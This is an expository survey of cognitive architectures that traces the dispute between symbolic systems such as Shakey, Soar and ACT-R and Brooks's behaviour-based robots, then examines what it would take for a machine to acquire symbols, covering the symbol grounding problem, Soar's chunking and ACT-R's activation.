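# Symbolic and behaviour-based cognitive architectures, and the problem of acquiring symbols

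## Symbolic and behaviour-based architectures, and how they came to be opposed

A cognitive architecture is the fixed set of memories, processes and interfaces that a mind or an artificial agent uses to learn and act, whatever the task. Psychologists build them as theories of human thought, and engineers build them as frameworks for programs and robots. Symbolic architectures hold their knowledge mainly as symbols, which are tokens with an arbitrary form, like words, that stand for things and combine by rule. Behaviour-based architectures, which came out of robotics in the 1980s, consist of simple behaviours that run side by side, each connecting sensing to action, with no central model of the world. The two camps disagreed about whether intelligence needs symbols at all, which led to the harder question of how a machine's symbols could get their meaning.

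### Architectures, representations and rules

The term "architecture" comes from computing. A computer's processor and memory stay the same whether it is playing a game or editing a manuscript, and only the program changes. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied this idea to people. What a person does depends on goals, circumstances and knowledge, and the architecture is the machinery that lets these take effect. Psychologists could ignore it if it worked perfectly, but its effects appear in slips of the tongue, errors of memory and limits of speed. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, adds that learning can change what the modules contain, but not the modules themselves or the links between them. So a machine can gain a new symbol only as content, through processes it had from the start.

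A representation is something inside a system that stands for something else and that the system can consult in its place. A road map does this for a driver, and a robot's stored record that a box is in a certain room does it for the robot.

Symbolic architectures usually store know-how as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the store of whatever the system is dealing with at the moment. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, repeat an example from a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, a thermostat made of four rules:

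- If the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees, stop.
- If it is below 32, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- If it is below 70 and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72 and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

Each rule is complete in itself, so a designer can add a fifth without rewriting the rest. But at 20 degrees with the furnace off, two of the rules match at once, and neither specifies which should act. A mechanism outside the rules has to select one, and much of what a symbolic architecture does is make such selections.

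The format is older than computers. In 1943 the logician Emil Post described logical systems as sets of rules for rewriting strings of marks. Sumers and colleagues show how such rules can divide by five. Their example starts with a star followed by eleven strokes. One rule removes five strokes from the right of the star and adds one to its left, and is applied as many times as possible. The process halts with two strokes, the star and one stroke, which a reader takes to mean "two, remainder one". The rules only rewrite marks, and the reader interprets the marks as numbers. Critics of symbolic machines later raised the same point about much larger systems.

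### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award in 1975 and used their lecture to develop a way of programming into a general theory of intelligence. The printed version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines a physical symbol system. Such a system's symbols are physical patterns that join into larger structures called expressions, and it has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

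Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. By general intelligent action they meant behaviour with the same scope as human action, which suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They compared the hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and stressed that it was empirical and could be false.

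The physical symbol system hypothesis is hard to refute. A single intelligent creature without symbols would disprove the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, but a defender can always answer that closer analysis will find the symbols. Failure to build an intelligent symbol system would not disprove the claim that such systems are sufficient either, since the right organisation may still be undiscovered.

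The definition of designation matters most for what follows. Newell and Simon knew that formal logic had advanced by "walking away from all that seemed relevant to meaning", and designation restores a link to objects. A symbol is about whatever it gives the system access to. The definition does not specify how the system acquires that access, so a link that a programmer wrote by hand meets it as well as any other.

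### Shakey, Soar and ACT-R

Between 1966 and 1972, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a mobile robot that represented its world in symbols. It had wheels, a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers, and a large computer controlled it by radio. Its model of the world was a collection of statements in predicate calculus, the logic of properties and relations. A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation. For example, inroom(o1, r2) records that object 1 is in room 2. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports, which show that the team chose these symbols. They fixed five classes of entity (doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot) and wrote the basic predicates for each. They described the set for objects as "purposely incomplete" and intended to add to it as their experiments required.

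Shakey's software produced some tokens of its own, such as the label d1 for a door, and it could store a successful plan in general form for later use. But d1 counted as a door because the team had put doors on the list of kinds of things, and the stored plans recombined actions that the team had programmed. The software could record another door, but it had no way to add a new kind of thing.

The team also adapted the robot's surroundings to fit the model. They coated its blocks in plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and lit the rooms to remove nearly all shadows. They replaced black with red because black reflected too little light for the range-finder.

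*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) gave the resulting style of control its usual name, the sense-model-plan-act framework. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was by then the framework's best-known opponent. In his account, the robot senses its surroundings and builds a model of them, a planner chooses a course of action using only the model, and the robot carries out the plan. Shakey and two later robots of this kind ran "excruciatingly slowly", and most of the computing went into perception and model-building. Almost nothing around them moved, though in some of Shakey's trials an experimenter secretly shifted a block, usually once in a run of many hours.

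Shakey's builders remember a less rigid machine. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes a top layer of software that monitored a plan as it ran and, if something went wrong, replanned from that point. To go through a doorway, Shakey used a short table of conditions and actions. The program ran down the table to the first condition that held, performed the matching action, and went back to the top, much like the thermostat with an order of priority added. Nilsson's volume also records a reflex that kept the robot still while a whisker was touching something. Brooks's label therefore fits the research that Shakey inspired better than it fits Shakey. His sharper complaint was that the framework behind that research let people work on robot intelligence without ever testing their ideas on a robot.

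Psychologists meanwhile used production rules to model the mind. Anderson (1982) based a theory of how people acquire skills on ACT, a production system he had published in 1976 that later developed into ACT-R. John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom wrote the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Both projects aimed at a theory of the whole mind. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) presents ACT-R as an answer to Newell's 1990 complaint that psychology had split the mind into specialisms and lost sight of how they fit together. Newell had written that "it is one mind that minds them all," and Soar was his best guess at its design. Laird explains that ACT-R is mainly for modelling people and Soar for building capable agents.

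ACT-R is a theory of the whole mind, but Anderson and colleagues concede that it had long concentrated on higher-level thought and left out perception and action, as a division of labour. This made the work manageable but postponed the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for. Sumers and colleagues say architectures like ACT-R became less popular within artificial intelligence because of two other limits. They work only where logical predicates can describe the domain, and they need many rules written in advance. Researchers still use ACT-R and Soar, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) tests how well language models can translate models written for either one.

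### Brooks's break, and Harnad's question

In the early 1980s, most researchers assumed that a robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system, according to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). In a September 1985 MIT memo, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks instead proposed the subsumption architecture, a stack of control layers in which upper layers can suppress the output of lower ones while the lower ones keep running. The memo demonstrated the architecture in a detailed simulation. By the time the journal version appeared under the same title in March 1986, the architecture had steered a real robot around a laboratory.

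Other researchers were moving in the same direction as Brooks. He credits Philip Agre and David Chapman with the observation that most of daily life is routine activity, with little planning or problem-solving. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling argued that an observer can properly describe a machine as having beliefs and goals even if the machine handles no symbols while it runs. On that view, attributing a belief to a robot might be useful even if the belief is not a separate item inside it.

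Brooks also argued that symbols had dominated for so long because they suited the computers of the day. Alan Turing had considered giving a thinking machine cameras, microphones and a body, but in 1948 he settled on games and code-breaking because they needed little contact with the outside world. The researchers who founded artificial intelligence at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College adopted search, the systematic exploration of possible steps towards a solution, and new programming languages soon made search easy to write. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, had produced small goal-seeking robots by the early 1950s, but it lost ground. Brooks was not a neutral historian, since he was a party to the dispute, but he applied his explanation to both sides. He said that vacuum tubes and the lack of a way to break behaviour into parts had also held cybernetics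 back.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) directly attacked Newell and Simon's symbol system hypothesis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". He argued that the meanings of the symbols in a symbolic program make no difference to its reasoning, and that the program makes sense only to an observer who knows from experience what the symbols stand for. He wanted a robot's representations to be grounded in its own sensors and movements, and reported that traditional symbols then soon became unnecessary. He objected to the detailed, general-purpose descriptions that Shakey's successors tried to build, and to explicit representations of goals. Critics often thought he rejected all inner models, but a later retrospective on his work, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that a robot may contain "representations which are partial models of the world".

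In the same year, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its lasting formulation, the symbol grounding problem. If symbols get their meaning only from their relations to other symbols, they are never connected to the things they stand for. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) reports that he compared this to a merry-go-round. Harnad kept the symbols and asked what could connect them to things, whereas Brooks had treated the missing connection as a reason to do without traditional symbols.

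### Three senses of "top-down" and "bottom-up"

Writers often sum up the quarrel as top-down against bottom-up, and the words mislead, because they have at least three meanings.

Brooks uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" to describe the order in which a designer works. Traditional artificial intelligence began at the top, with thought and reason, while his own group began with physical machines that carry out tasks in the world. Shakey's team worked top-down in this sense. They planned to use existing vision methods and do no extensive research on vision, but Kuipers and colleagues recall that very little existed, so the team had to start a vision project.

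"Top-down" and "bottom-up" can also describe the direction in which information flows through a running system. Signals that travel from the sensors towards reasoning go bottom-up, and goals or expectations that steer perception act top-down. One architecture can do both. In ACT-R, a rule can send the visual system a request for the location of something red, and the visual system sends back a location. Brooks's robots are designed from the bottom up, but their upper layers override lower ones.

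Finally, "top-down" and "bottom-up" can describe the order in which a system learns. Anderson's theory of skill is top-down in this sense, since people first learn facts about a task and then turn them into rules for doing it. Taniguchi and colleagues want robots that learn nearly everything bottom-up, from their own sensor and movement data. A system designed bottom-up need not learn bottom-up. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a bottom-up design, but its designers wrote every layer and it did not learn. In the sections that follow, the two terms refer to the order of design unless otherwise stated.

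### Neural networks, the third tradition

A further usage turns the words into names for families of systems. Serov (2026), in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, equates "top-down" with symbolic architectures and "bottom-up" with subsymbolic ones, most of which use neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training on examples adjusts the strengths. Today's language models belong to this tradition. (Serov counts Soar and ACT-R as hybrids, because numerical processes in both help to decide which rule or memory to use. Their knowledge still consists mainly of symbol structures and rules, and they are the standard examples of symbolic architectures.)

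Neural networks and Brooks's robots have little in common, although they have been given the same label. Brooks stated in a footnote in 1990 that his work was "completely unrelated" to neural networks. Newell and colleagues also treated networks as separate from their own symbolic architectures, and left them to another chapter of the same book. People wire a subsumption robot's behaviours by hand, whereas a neural network gets its connection strengths from data and may never have a body. The two presumably came to share a label because neither starts with a designer's list of predicates.

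Learning from data also depends on people. Serov points out that someone who trains a network to recognise an object first collects photographs of that object, and so has already decided what the network is to find. The photographs supply the network's categories, as a table of predicates supplied Shakey's. Brooks's early robots avoided the difficulty by having no symbols of this kind. The question remains how a machine could acquire a symbol that nobody gave it.

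## What it takes to acquire a symbol

A symbol stands for something else, and its form must be arbitrary. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels (2008) contrasts symbols with a statue of a saint, which stands for the saint by looking like the saint, and with smoke, which is a sign of fire because fire causes it. The word "mug" neither looks like a mug nor is caused by one, so a person has to learn the convention. Unlike statues and smoke, words also combine into statements.

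### Harnad's eight properties

Combining by rule requires a system of symbols. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), drew on the theory of computation for a definition of a symbol system with eight properties:

1. It has physical tokens with arbitrary forms, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
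4. The rules operate on the shape of the tokens alone and take no account of meaning.
5. They work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive, with no smaller tokens inside them.
7. Others are composite, strings made from the primitive ones.
8. A reader can systematically give a meaning to the whole system and to every part of it.

Written arithmetic has all eight properties. A child can add long columns of figures by following rules about which mark to write under which, without thinking about quantities, and every correct line can still be read as a statement about quantities.

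The eighth property is harder to satisfy than it looks. In *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, Harnad (1992) contrasts it with astrology, which attaches fanciful meanings to the positions of the stars. In a symbol system, the meanings must stay coherent across every combination the rules allow. Logicians can express all the truths of propositional logic with only "and" and "not", or with only "or" and "not", and there is a systematic way to read one version as the other. Very few such swaps are possible, and exchanging some other pair of symbols would probably leave no coherent reading.

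Harnad uses a thermostat to show why a symbol system's rules must be explicit. An observer can describe a thermostat as following a rule to switch the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it. But in a simple wall thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch, and the rule is not written anywhere in the device. The thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule but does not follow it, a distinction Harnad takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Observers can describe almost anything as obeying rules, so if the description were enough, almost everything would be a symbol system.

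Newell and Simon's thermostat of four production rules might keep a house at much the same temperature as a metal-strip thermostat, but it is a different kind of machine. Unlike the metal strip, it has rules written as strings of tokens. A program compares these strings with the current temperature, and a designer can change what the machine does by editing them.

Harnad's definition leaves open who does the interpreting, so a pocket calculator meets it even if the only interpreter is the person holding it.

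### Computer symbols and human symbols

Programmers use "symbol" for something narrower. In LISP, a programming language long popular in artificial intelligence, a symbol is a memory address that points to a record containing a printable name and perhaps a value, a function or a list of properties. Steels calls these c-symbols, for computer science, and contrasts them with m-symbols, the meaning-oriented symbols that philosophers, linguists and art historians study. A large LISP program may create and discard hundreds of thousands of c-symbols. A programmer can write a neural network in LISP, but that doesn't mean the network reasons in symbols. Steels blames the shared word for "the greatest terminological confusion in the history of science". The superlative is hard to defend, but the confusion matters here because creating a new c-symbol is routine for a machine, as it was for Shakey's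 software whenever it labelled a door.

Taniguchi and colleagues, in their 2015 survey of robots that form symbols, list three features of human symbols that the older tradition neglected. Human symbols are grounded, since a symbol has no meaning unless something connects or interprets it. They are changeable, since no objectively correct set of symbols exists for a society to adopt. They are also social, since what one person has in mind differs from the system that a community shares. For these reasons, they call Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed, arguing that he started from c-symbols and almost ignored change and society.

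This criticism is fair if the aim is a robot that talks with people, as it is for these researchers. It is weaker for a robot that uses a token only in its own planning, because such a token could be useful and refer to something even if no other agent ever used it. A test of symbol acquisition should therefore accept success in action as well as in communication.

### Discriminating, identifying and describing

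Harnad divides what people can do with the things around them into several abilities, three of which show how far a machine can get without symbols. To discriminate is to judge whether two things are the same or different, and how different they are. This judgment is relative, and a person can make it about two unfamiliar tools without knowing what either is for. To identify is to give the same response, usually a name, to all members of a class, treating them as equivalent. Identifying something, for example as a horse, is an absolute judgment.

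Identification is harder because no object looks exactly the same twice. The system has to find features that stay constant from one view to the next and also distinguish the class from others that look like it. Harnad adds that the possible confusions depend on what the system has encountered so far. A robot that has seen only plates and mugs could sort them perfectly by height, but it would mistake the first vase it saw for a mug.

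Describing requires a further step. A machine that produces the token "horse" whenever a horse appears has a label for horses, but it has not stated that this is a horse, because it has nothing that works like "this" or "is". It also cannot use "horse" in any other statement. Harnad calls such a collection of names an "inert taxonomy". Names become symbols in the full sense when the system can combine them by rule into propositions that are true or false.

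### Acquisition and its neighbours

Suppose that a kitchen robot has symbols for plates, bowls and glasses, along with rules for washing them and putting them away. It then finds a mug in the sink, which its designers did not anticipate. Researchers have different names for the several things that could happen next.

After encountering several mugs, the robot might learn to treat them as one category and put a new mug on the same shelf. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, note that a system can form categories from its own sensor data without labelled examples. They reserve the word "concept" for something richer that allows inferences from one sense to another and is connected with language. For example, a person who hears the word "apple" can infer a colour and a taste. The robot may have neither a concept of mugs in this sense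 nor a token for them.

Symbol grounding, by contrast, starts with a token that needs a connection to things. An engineer could load the word "mug" into the robot's vocabulary and leave the robot to find out what the word applies to. Steels counts a symbol as grounded if an effective method constrains which objects it applies to, such as a program that examines sensor data and decides whether an object fits. If the engineer wrote that program too, the robot's symbol would be connected to mugs, but the robot would have acquired nothing for itself.

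Anchoring, which is narrower still, means keeping a symbol attached to one object while the sensor data change. In *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrolled corridors with a camera and an electronic nose. When the robot saw a rubbish bin that matched nothing it had on record, its software created an anchor, which joined an arbitrary label such as Gar-1 to the bin's colour, position and smell. The anchor remained when the bin was out of view, and it kept the stored smell while new camera data replaced the old. When somebody took a bin away during one run, a "life" value in its anchor fell as the robot failed to see the bin where it should have been, and eventually the software deleted the anchor. The labels were new, but the category came from the engineers, who had trained the vision system to detect bins. The kitchen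 robot could likewise label its first mug "object-22", track it without error from sink to cupboard, and still have no category that includes other mugs.

In Taniguchi and colleagues' account of symbol emergence, each member of a community forms categories by acting on the world, and the members develop shared signs by communicating with one another. The shared system then limits how each member can use a sign and still be understood. A small example would be several kitchen robots settling on a common token for mugs.

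Symbol acquisition here means that a single system gains a symbol it was not built with, which includes learning the symbol's category and grounding the symbol. Emergence is one way this can happen, and anchoring helps a robot use the symbol it has acquired.

### Five conditions

None of these authors offers a test for symbol acquisition as a whole, but their requirements combine into a working one. A system has acquired a symbol if what it has gained meets five conditions:

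1. New: the designers did not build the category in.
2. Recognisable: the system recognises new members of the category through its own sensors.
3. Usable in absence: a token stands for the category when no member is present.
4. Combinable: the token combines with other tokens by rule.
5. Effective: use of the token guides action or communication correctly.

The requirement for a new category comes from Steels. He accepts that Shakey's symbols had a working link to the world, but objects that their meanings came from its designers. He makes the same objection to robots that learn from examples, since people choose the examples and supply the words. The first condition is deliberately weaker than Steels's standard. A robot meets it whether it learns the category of mugs from a teacher's labelled examples or groups mugs without prompting. Steels would accept only the second robot as a solution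 to the grounding problem, so the difference is worth recording.

Recognition means what Harnad calls identification, but the test also requires the robot to use its own sensors, not a list someone typed in. This limits the test to things a robot can sense. Steels gives "serendipity" and "holy water" as examples of symbols that no perceptual process can ground.

A symbol must be usable when the thing it refers to is absent, because a representation's purpose is to stand in for something else, as a broomstick stands in for a horse in Steels's example of a child's game. The requirement that tokens combine by rule comes from Harnad, who proposes two tests for a grounded symbol system. The formal test checks whether the system has the eight properties of a symbol system, and the behavioural test checks whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to.

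The condition on effective use draws on Steels's account of communication, in which a speaker goes from an object to a category to a word, and a listener goes from the word back to the object. The condition includes the word "correctly" partly because of the philosopher Vincent Müller's *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015), which argues that meaning requires a standard of right and wrong use. If a robot could apply its mug token to saucepans without this counting as a mistake, the token would not mean mugs.

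A system that met all five conditions might still have no experience of understanding anything. Müller separates the "easy" problem of reproducing what meaning enables a system to do from the "hard" problem of how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves consciousness. The five conditions address only the easy problem. Harnad similarly concedes that his own tests cannot guarantee that a model has captured subjective meaning.

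### A thermostat, a bee and a mug

The metal-strip thermostat responds correctly to new instances of "too cold", detecting each cold evening with its own sensor. It meets none of the other requirements. Its designer fixed the category, and once the room is warm nothing in the device stands for cold. Its switch has two distinct positions, but Taniguchi and colleagues warn against treating every discrete state as a symbol, and the positions have nothing to combine with. The four-rule thermostat has tokens for the temperature and the furnace that recur in several rules, so it partly meets the requirement for combination, but its categories still came from its programmers.

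A bee that learns which flowers provide food has gained a category it was not born with, though it inherited its taste for sugar and its eyesight. Bees can also recognise new members of a category. In experiments, honeybees that had learned to match identical photographs went on to match a star-shaped flower with a different star-shaped flower they had never seen, and a landscape with a new landscape. The bee also acts on the category it has learned, using it to find food.

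It is less clear whether a bee can use a token to stand for something. Researchers writing in The Conversation describe training bees for 50 trials to match an N-shaped sign with the number two and an upside-down T with the number three. The bees reached about 75 per cent accuracy and carried the skill over to new patterns, colours and shapes. But bees that had learned to go from the sign to the number could not go from the number to the sign, and bees trained in the other direction could not reverse the task either. A person who knows what "2" means can do both, as Steels's speaker and listener do. The experimenters also supplied the signs, and the task did not require the bees to combine them. The bees are therefore an example of category learning that stops short of acquiring a symbol.

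The kitchen robot cannot learn what a mug is from one example, because a single object belongs to many categories. The first mug might be blue and wet and have a handle, and the robot cannot yet tell which of these properties will matter. Taddeo and Floridi raise the same difficulty about horses in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005): from one white horse, a machine cannot tell that the four legs count and the whiteness does not. After several mugs, the robot might settle on objects that hold liquid and have a handle it can hook a finger through. If it then recognises a mug of another colour and size, it has acquired a category that it can apply to new objects.

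Next the robot needs a token, which can have any form, say K7. The token has to be available when the cupboard is shut and no mug is in sight, so that the robot can form the goal of fetching one. It also has to follow the rules that already govern the robot's tokens for bowls and plates, so that the robot can represent "K7 in the sink" and "no K7 on the table", and can work out that a K7 in the sink needs washing. Finally, the robot has to use the token correctly. It should pick up mugs by the handle, bring one when somebody wants tea, and not bring a measuring jug. A jug also holds liquid and has a handle, so the robot may have to revise its category after its first mistake.

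### The zero semantical commitment condition

The five conditions don't specify how much help the robot may have. The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi allow almost none. They argue that a solution to the symbol grounding problem must explain how an agent develops meanings for its symbols from scratch. They call this requirement, which has three clauses, the zero semantical commitment condition.

Clause (a) rules out innate meanings, so the kitchen robot may not start with a hidden description of mugs. Clause (b) rules out meanings supplied later from outside by anyone who already understands them, which excludes both an engineer who uploads a definition of "mug" and a teacher who labels the examples. Clause (c) allows the agent computational, perceptual, procedural and even "educational" abilities of its own, as long as none of them is semantic to begin with. The clauses are meant to prevent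 circularity, because an explanation of where meaning comes from fails if it assumes some meaning at the start.

Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and found that every one broke the condition, including Harnad's plan to have neural networks connect names to things. If people train a network on examples they have chosen, the meanings come from outside. In their view, a network that groups unlabelled data also breaks the condition, because it needs built-in biases and feature detectors, and somebody still has to check that the groups make sense.

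That verdict on unlabelled data exposes a weakness in the condition. Clause (c) permits a camera because it counts as a perceptual ability, while clause (a) forbids a tendency to group objects by shape because it counts as a semantic resource. An engineer chose both, and the line between them is not obvious. Every learner also needs such tendencies. Any collection of crockery can be sorted in countless ways, and a robot with no tendency to favour some of them would never learn to group mugs together.

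Infants would fail the condition as well, so if it were a test of who has acquired symbols, no child would pass. Harnad notes that evolution has equipped infants to detect certain features of what they see, which looks like the sort of resource that clause (a) forbids. Clause (b) is a bigger problem, because infants learn from their parents, who already have a command of meanings. Taniguchi and colleagues describe how infants first form categories of objects by handling them, then make sounds and gestures that their parents interpret and correct, so that the child's signs gradually move towards those of the community.

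Müller takes the objection further, arguing that an agent must be directed towards something to mean anything. He reads the condition as excluding goals that are inborn or come from outside. Taddeo and Floridi later offered a solution in which the meaning of a symbol begins as an internal state of the agent that corresponds to an action it performs, such as following a wall. They insist that the purpose of the action plays no part. Müller replies that a machine with a goal breaks the condition, and that without a goal nothing it does can succeed or fail, so its behaviour has no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the light.

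The point about infants has a good answer. Taddeo and Floridi set a condition on explanations, and they say outright that a strategy can break it and still work in a real machine. A child learning "mug" from a parent does not explain how there came to be meanings for parents to pass on. But this answer also limits the condition to theories of how meaning first arose, which Müller thinks is a question about the development of species. The condition no longer decides whether a particular robot has acquired a particular symbol, and a robot that learned about mugs with some help would be in the same position as a child.

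The clauses are still useful for finding out how much help a robot had. One robot might have needed only a built-in preference for grouping things by shape, another a teacher's label for every new kind of crockery, and a third, like Shakey, a programmer to write the category. All three kinds of help break the zero semantical commitment condition, but only the last fails the test of newness.

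## Soar and ACT-R, and where their symbols come from

Soar and ACT-R both learn while they run, and either can finish a task with rules and facts in memory that no programmer wrote. Whether this counts as acquiring symbols depends on what the new rules and facts are made of. To find out, we can follow each architecture through a decision and the learning that results.

### How Soar makes a decision

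Soar chooses between operators, which are actions that can be internal, like adding two numbers, or external, like turning a robot's wheels. All the rules that match working memory fire together, and each contributes one piece of knowledge about which operators are possible, which are better, or how to carry one out. The rules therefore don't compete as they could in the four-rule thermostat, where each rule was itself an action and two rules could clash.

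Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates this with an agent that has to build a tower of blocks at a particular spot. Its decision cycle has five phases:

1. Input. New data from perception and long-term memory arrive in working memory, for example that block C is on block A and that nothing is on block C.
2. Elaboration. Every matching rule fires, and this repeats until no new rule matches. Some rules add descriptions, such as a label for any object close enough to pick up. Others propose operators. A rule that proposes moving any uncovered block off another block and onto the table will fire three times if there are three such blocks, creating three operators. Other rules evaluate the proposals, for example by rejecting any that would move a block already in the tower.
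3. Selection. A fixed procedure compares the evaluations and selects one operator.
4. Application. Rules that match the selected operator fire and carry it out, in this case by writing a motor command into working memory.
5. Output. Soar sends the command to the arm, and the cycle starts again.

A proposal lasts only while the conditions that triggered it hold. If a rule proposes that a robot move forward while its path is clear, the proposal disappears when an obstacle comes within range. *Cognitive Robotics Using the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, Kinkade and colleagues, 2012) reports that the cycle consistently takes less than 50 milliseconds on ordinary hardware and averages less than one millisecond.

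Soar's rules can test only what working memory contains. Each item there is a triple, such as (C, on, A) or (C, colour, red). A rule cannot take a property of a block into account unless a triple records it.

### Impasses and chunking

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, when their evaluations do not decide between several proposed operators, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator. It then creates a substate, a separate area of working memory, and runs the same decision cycle there to resolve the impasse. In the substate, it can plan, search its long-term memories or ask a person for help.

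Suppose the agent's goal is to move block A to the tower. Red block C is on A, and green block D is on B. The rules propose moving C to the table and moving D to the table, but no rule evaluates the two proposals, so there is a tie. In the substate, Soar uses its rules about the effects of actions to predict that moving C would uncover A and moving D would not. A rule in the substate therefore marks the proposal to move C as the best one. Soar then chooses that move and deletes the substate.

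Before the reasoning disappears, chunking turns it into a new rule. Soar starts from the result and finds the rule that produced it, then the items that rule tested, then the rules that produced those items, and continues back until it reaches items that existed before the impasse. Those items become the conditions of the new rule, the result becomes its action, and variables replace the particular blocks:

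- If the goal is to move block x, block y is on block x, and there is a proposal to move y to the table, mark that proposal as best.

The rule does not mention colour because no step in the reasoning tested it. The next time another block is in the way, the rule fires during elaboration and no impasse occurs. Soar has replaced a chain of deliberate steps with a single fast one, much as a person no longer has to work out a familiar move.

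The new rule contains the terms "goal", "block", "on", "table" and "move", all of which the agent already had. This follows from how chunking works. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, specify that a new rule's conditions come from items above the subgoal (the older name for a substate) that helped to determine the result. The rule's action is the result, which existing rules put together.

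Soar can produce new tokens. Rosenbloom and his co-authors note that a rule can create a new object if its action contains a variable that its conditions do not. But such a token is new in the way that Shakey's d1 was, since the rule that creates it also specifies what kind of thing it is. Soar can also learn, through chunking, to apply a label. If an agent worked out in a substate that a stack was unstable by comparing heights and widths, chunking would produce a rule that goes straight from those measurements to the label "unstable". The agent would then recognise unstable stacks faster, but someone would already have written the label and the reasoning behind it.

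Soar's other forms of learning are also limited to the terms that perception and the existing rules supply. Reinforcement learning adjusts numbers attached to rules, so a robot might learn to prefer turning left when an object is on its left. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of working memory at the end of each decision. Semantic memory holds facts, which the agent has to store deliberately.

### ACT-R's chunks and buffers

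In ACT-R, a chunk is a unit of stored factual knowledge and is unrelated to chunking in Soar. It has a name and a set of labelled slots with values. The chunk for an addition fact might have the slots "first number", "second number" and "sum", with the values 3, 4 and 7.

Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) describe ACT-R as an architecture with separate modules for vision, hand movements, current goals and declarative memory, which stores facts. Each module communicates with the rest of the system through one or more small stores called buffers. Production rules can test the contents of the buffers but not most of what happens inside the modules. About every 50 milliseconds, ACT-R selects one of the matching rules, based on how useful each has been plus some random noise, and that rule changes the buffers or sends a request to a module. Only one rule fires at a time, whereas Soar fires all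 matching rules in parallel.

Suppose the goal buffer holds a chunk for the problem 3 + 4, with the answer slot empty. One rule requests a chunk from declarative memory whose first two slots are 3 and 4. When the chunk arrives in the retrieval buffer, another rule copies its sum, 7, into the answer slot.

ACT-R can then merge the two rules through a process called production compilation. When the goal is to add 3 and 4, the merged rule answers 7 without a memory search. In his comparison of the two architectures, Laird points out that a merged rule in ACT-R starts with a low utility, so ACT-R has to learn it several times before it displaces the rules it came from. A rule that Soar learns by chunking is available immediately. ACT-R's slower method is meant to match how people improve with practice. In both architectures, the new rule contains only what was already in the original rules and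 facts.

ACT-R also gains new chunks whenever it clears a buffer, because it saves the contents to declarative memory. A model that has just solved 3 + 4 will have a chunk recording that it did so. The chunk is a new fact that uses the same slots as the problem.

### Activation

Activation decides which chunk ACT-R retrieves, and how quickly. Each chunk has an activation value, A:

A = B + spreading activation + noise

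B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

B is the base-level activation, which rises each time ACT-R uses the chunk and then decays. The t values are the times since each past use, in seconds, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Spreading activation is a boost from related items in the buffers, such as the current goal. Noise is a small random amount that makes the model's behaviour vary, as a person's does.

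For a chunk that ACT-R used 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, the three terms are 1, 0.316 and 0.1. They add up to 1.416, so B is the natural logarithm of 1.416, or about 0.35. If ACT-R does not use the chunk for another 100 seconds, the terms shrink to 0.100, 0.095 and 0.071, and B falls to about −1.33. The most recent use contributed most of the total at first, but after the delay the three uses contribute similar amounts.

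When several chunks match a request, ACT-R favours the one with the highest activation. Higher activation also makes retrieval faster, and retrieval fails if activation is too low. This gives a quantitative account of why people forget facts they rarely use. Ritter and his co-authors consider memory ACT-R's strongest area, since the architecture began as a model of memory.

Activation does not affect what a chunk contains. A chunk with slots for colour and height can become easier or harder to retrieve, but practice cannot give it a slot for handles. ACT-R's rules also cannot test a chunk's activation value, although a model can detect that a retrieval was slow. Laird describes a "wall" between the data that an agent reasons about and the numbers that the architecture keeps about those data.

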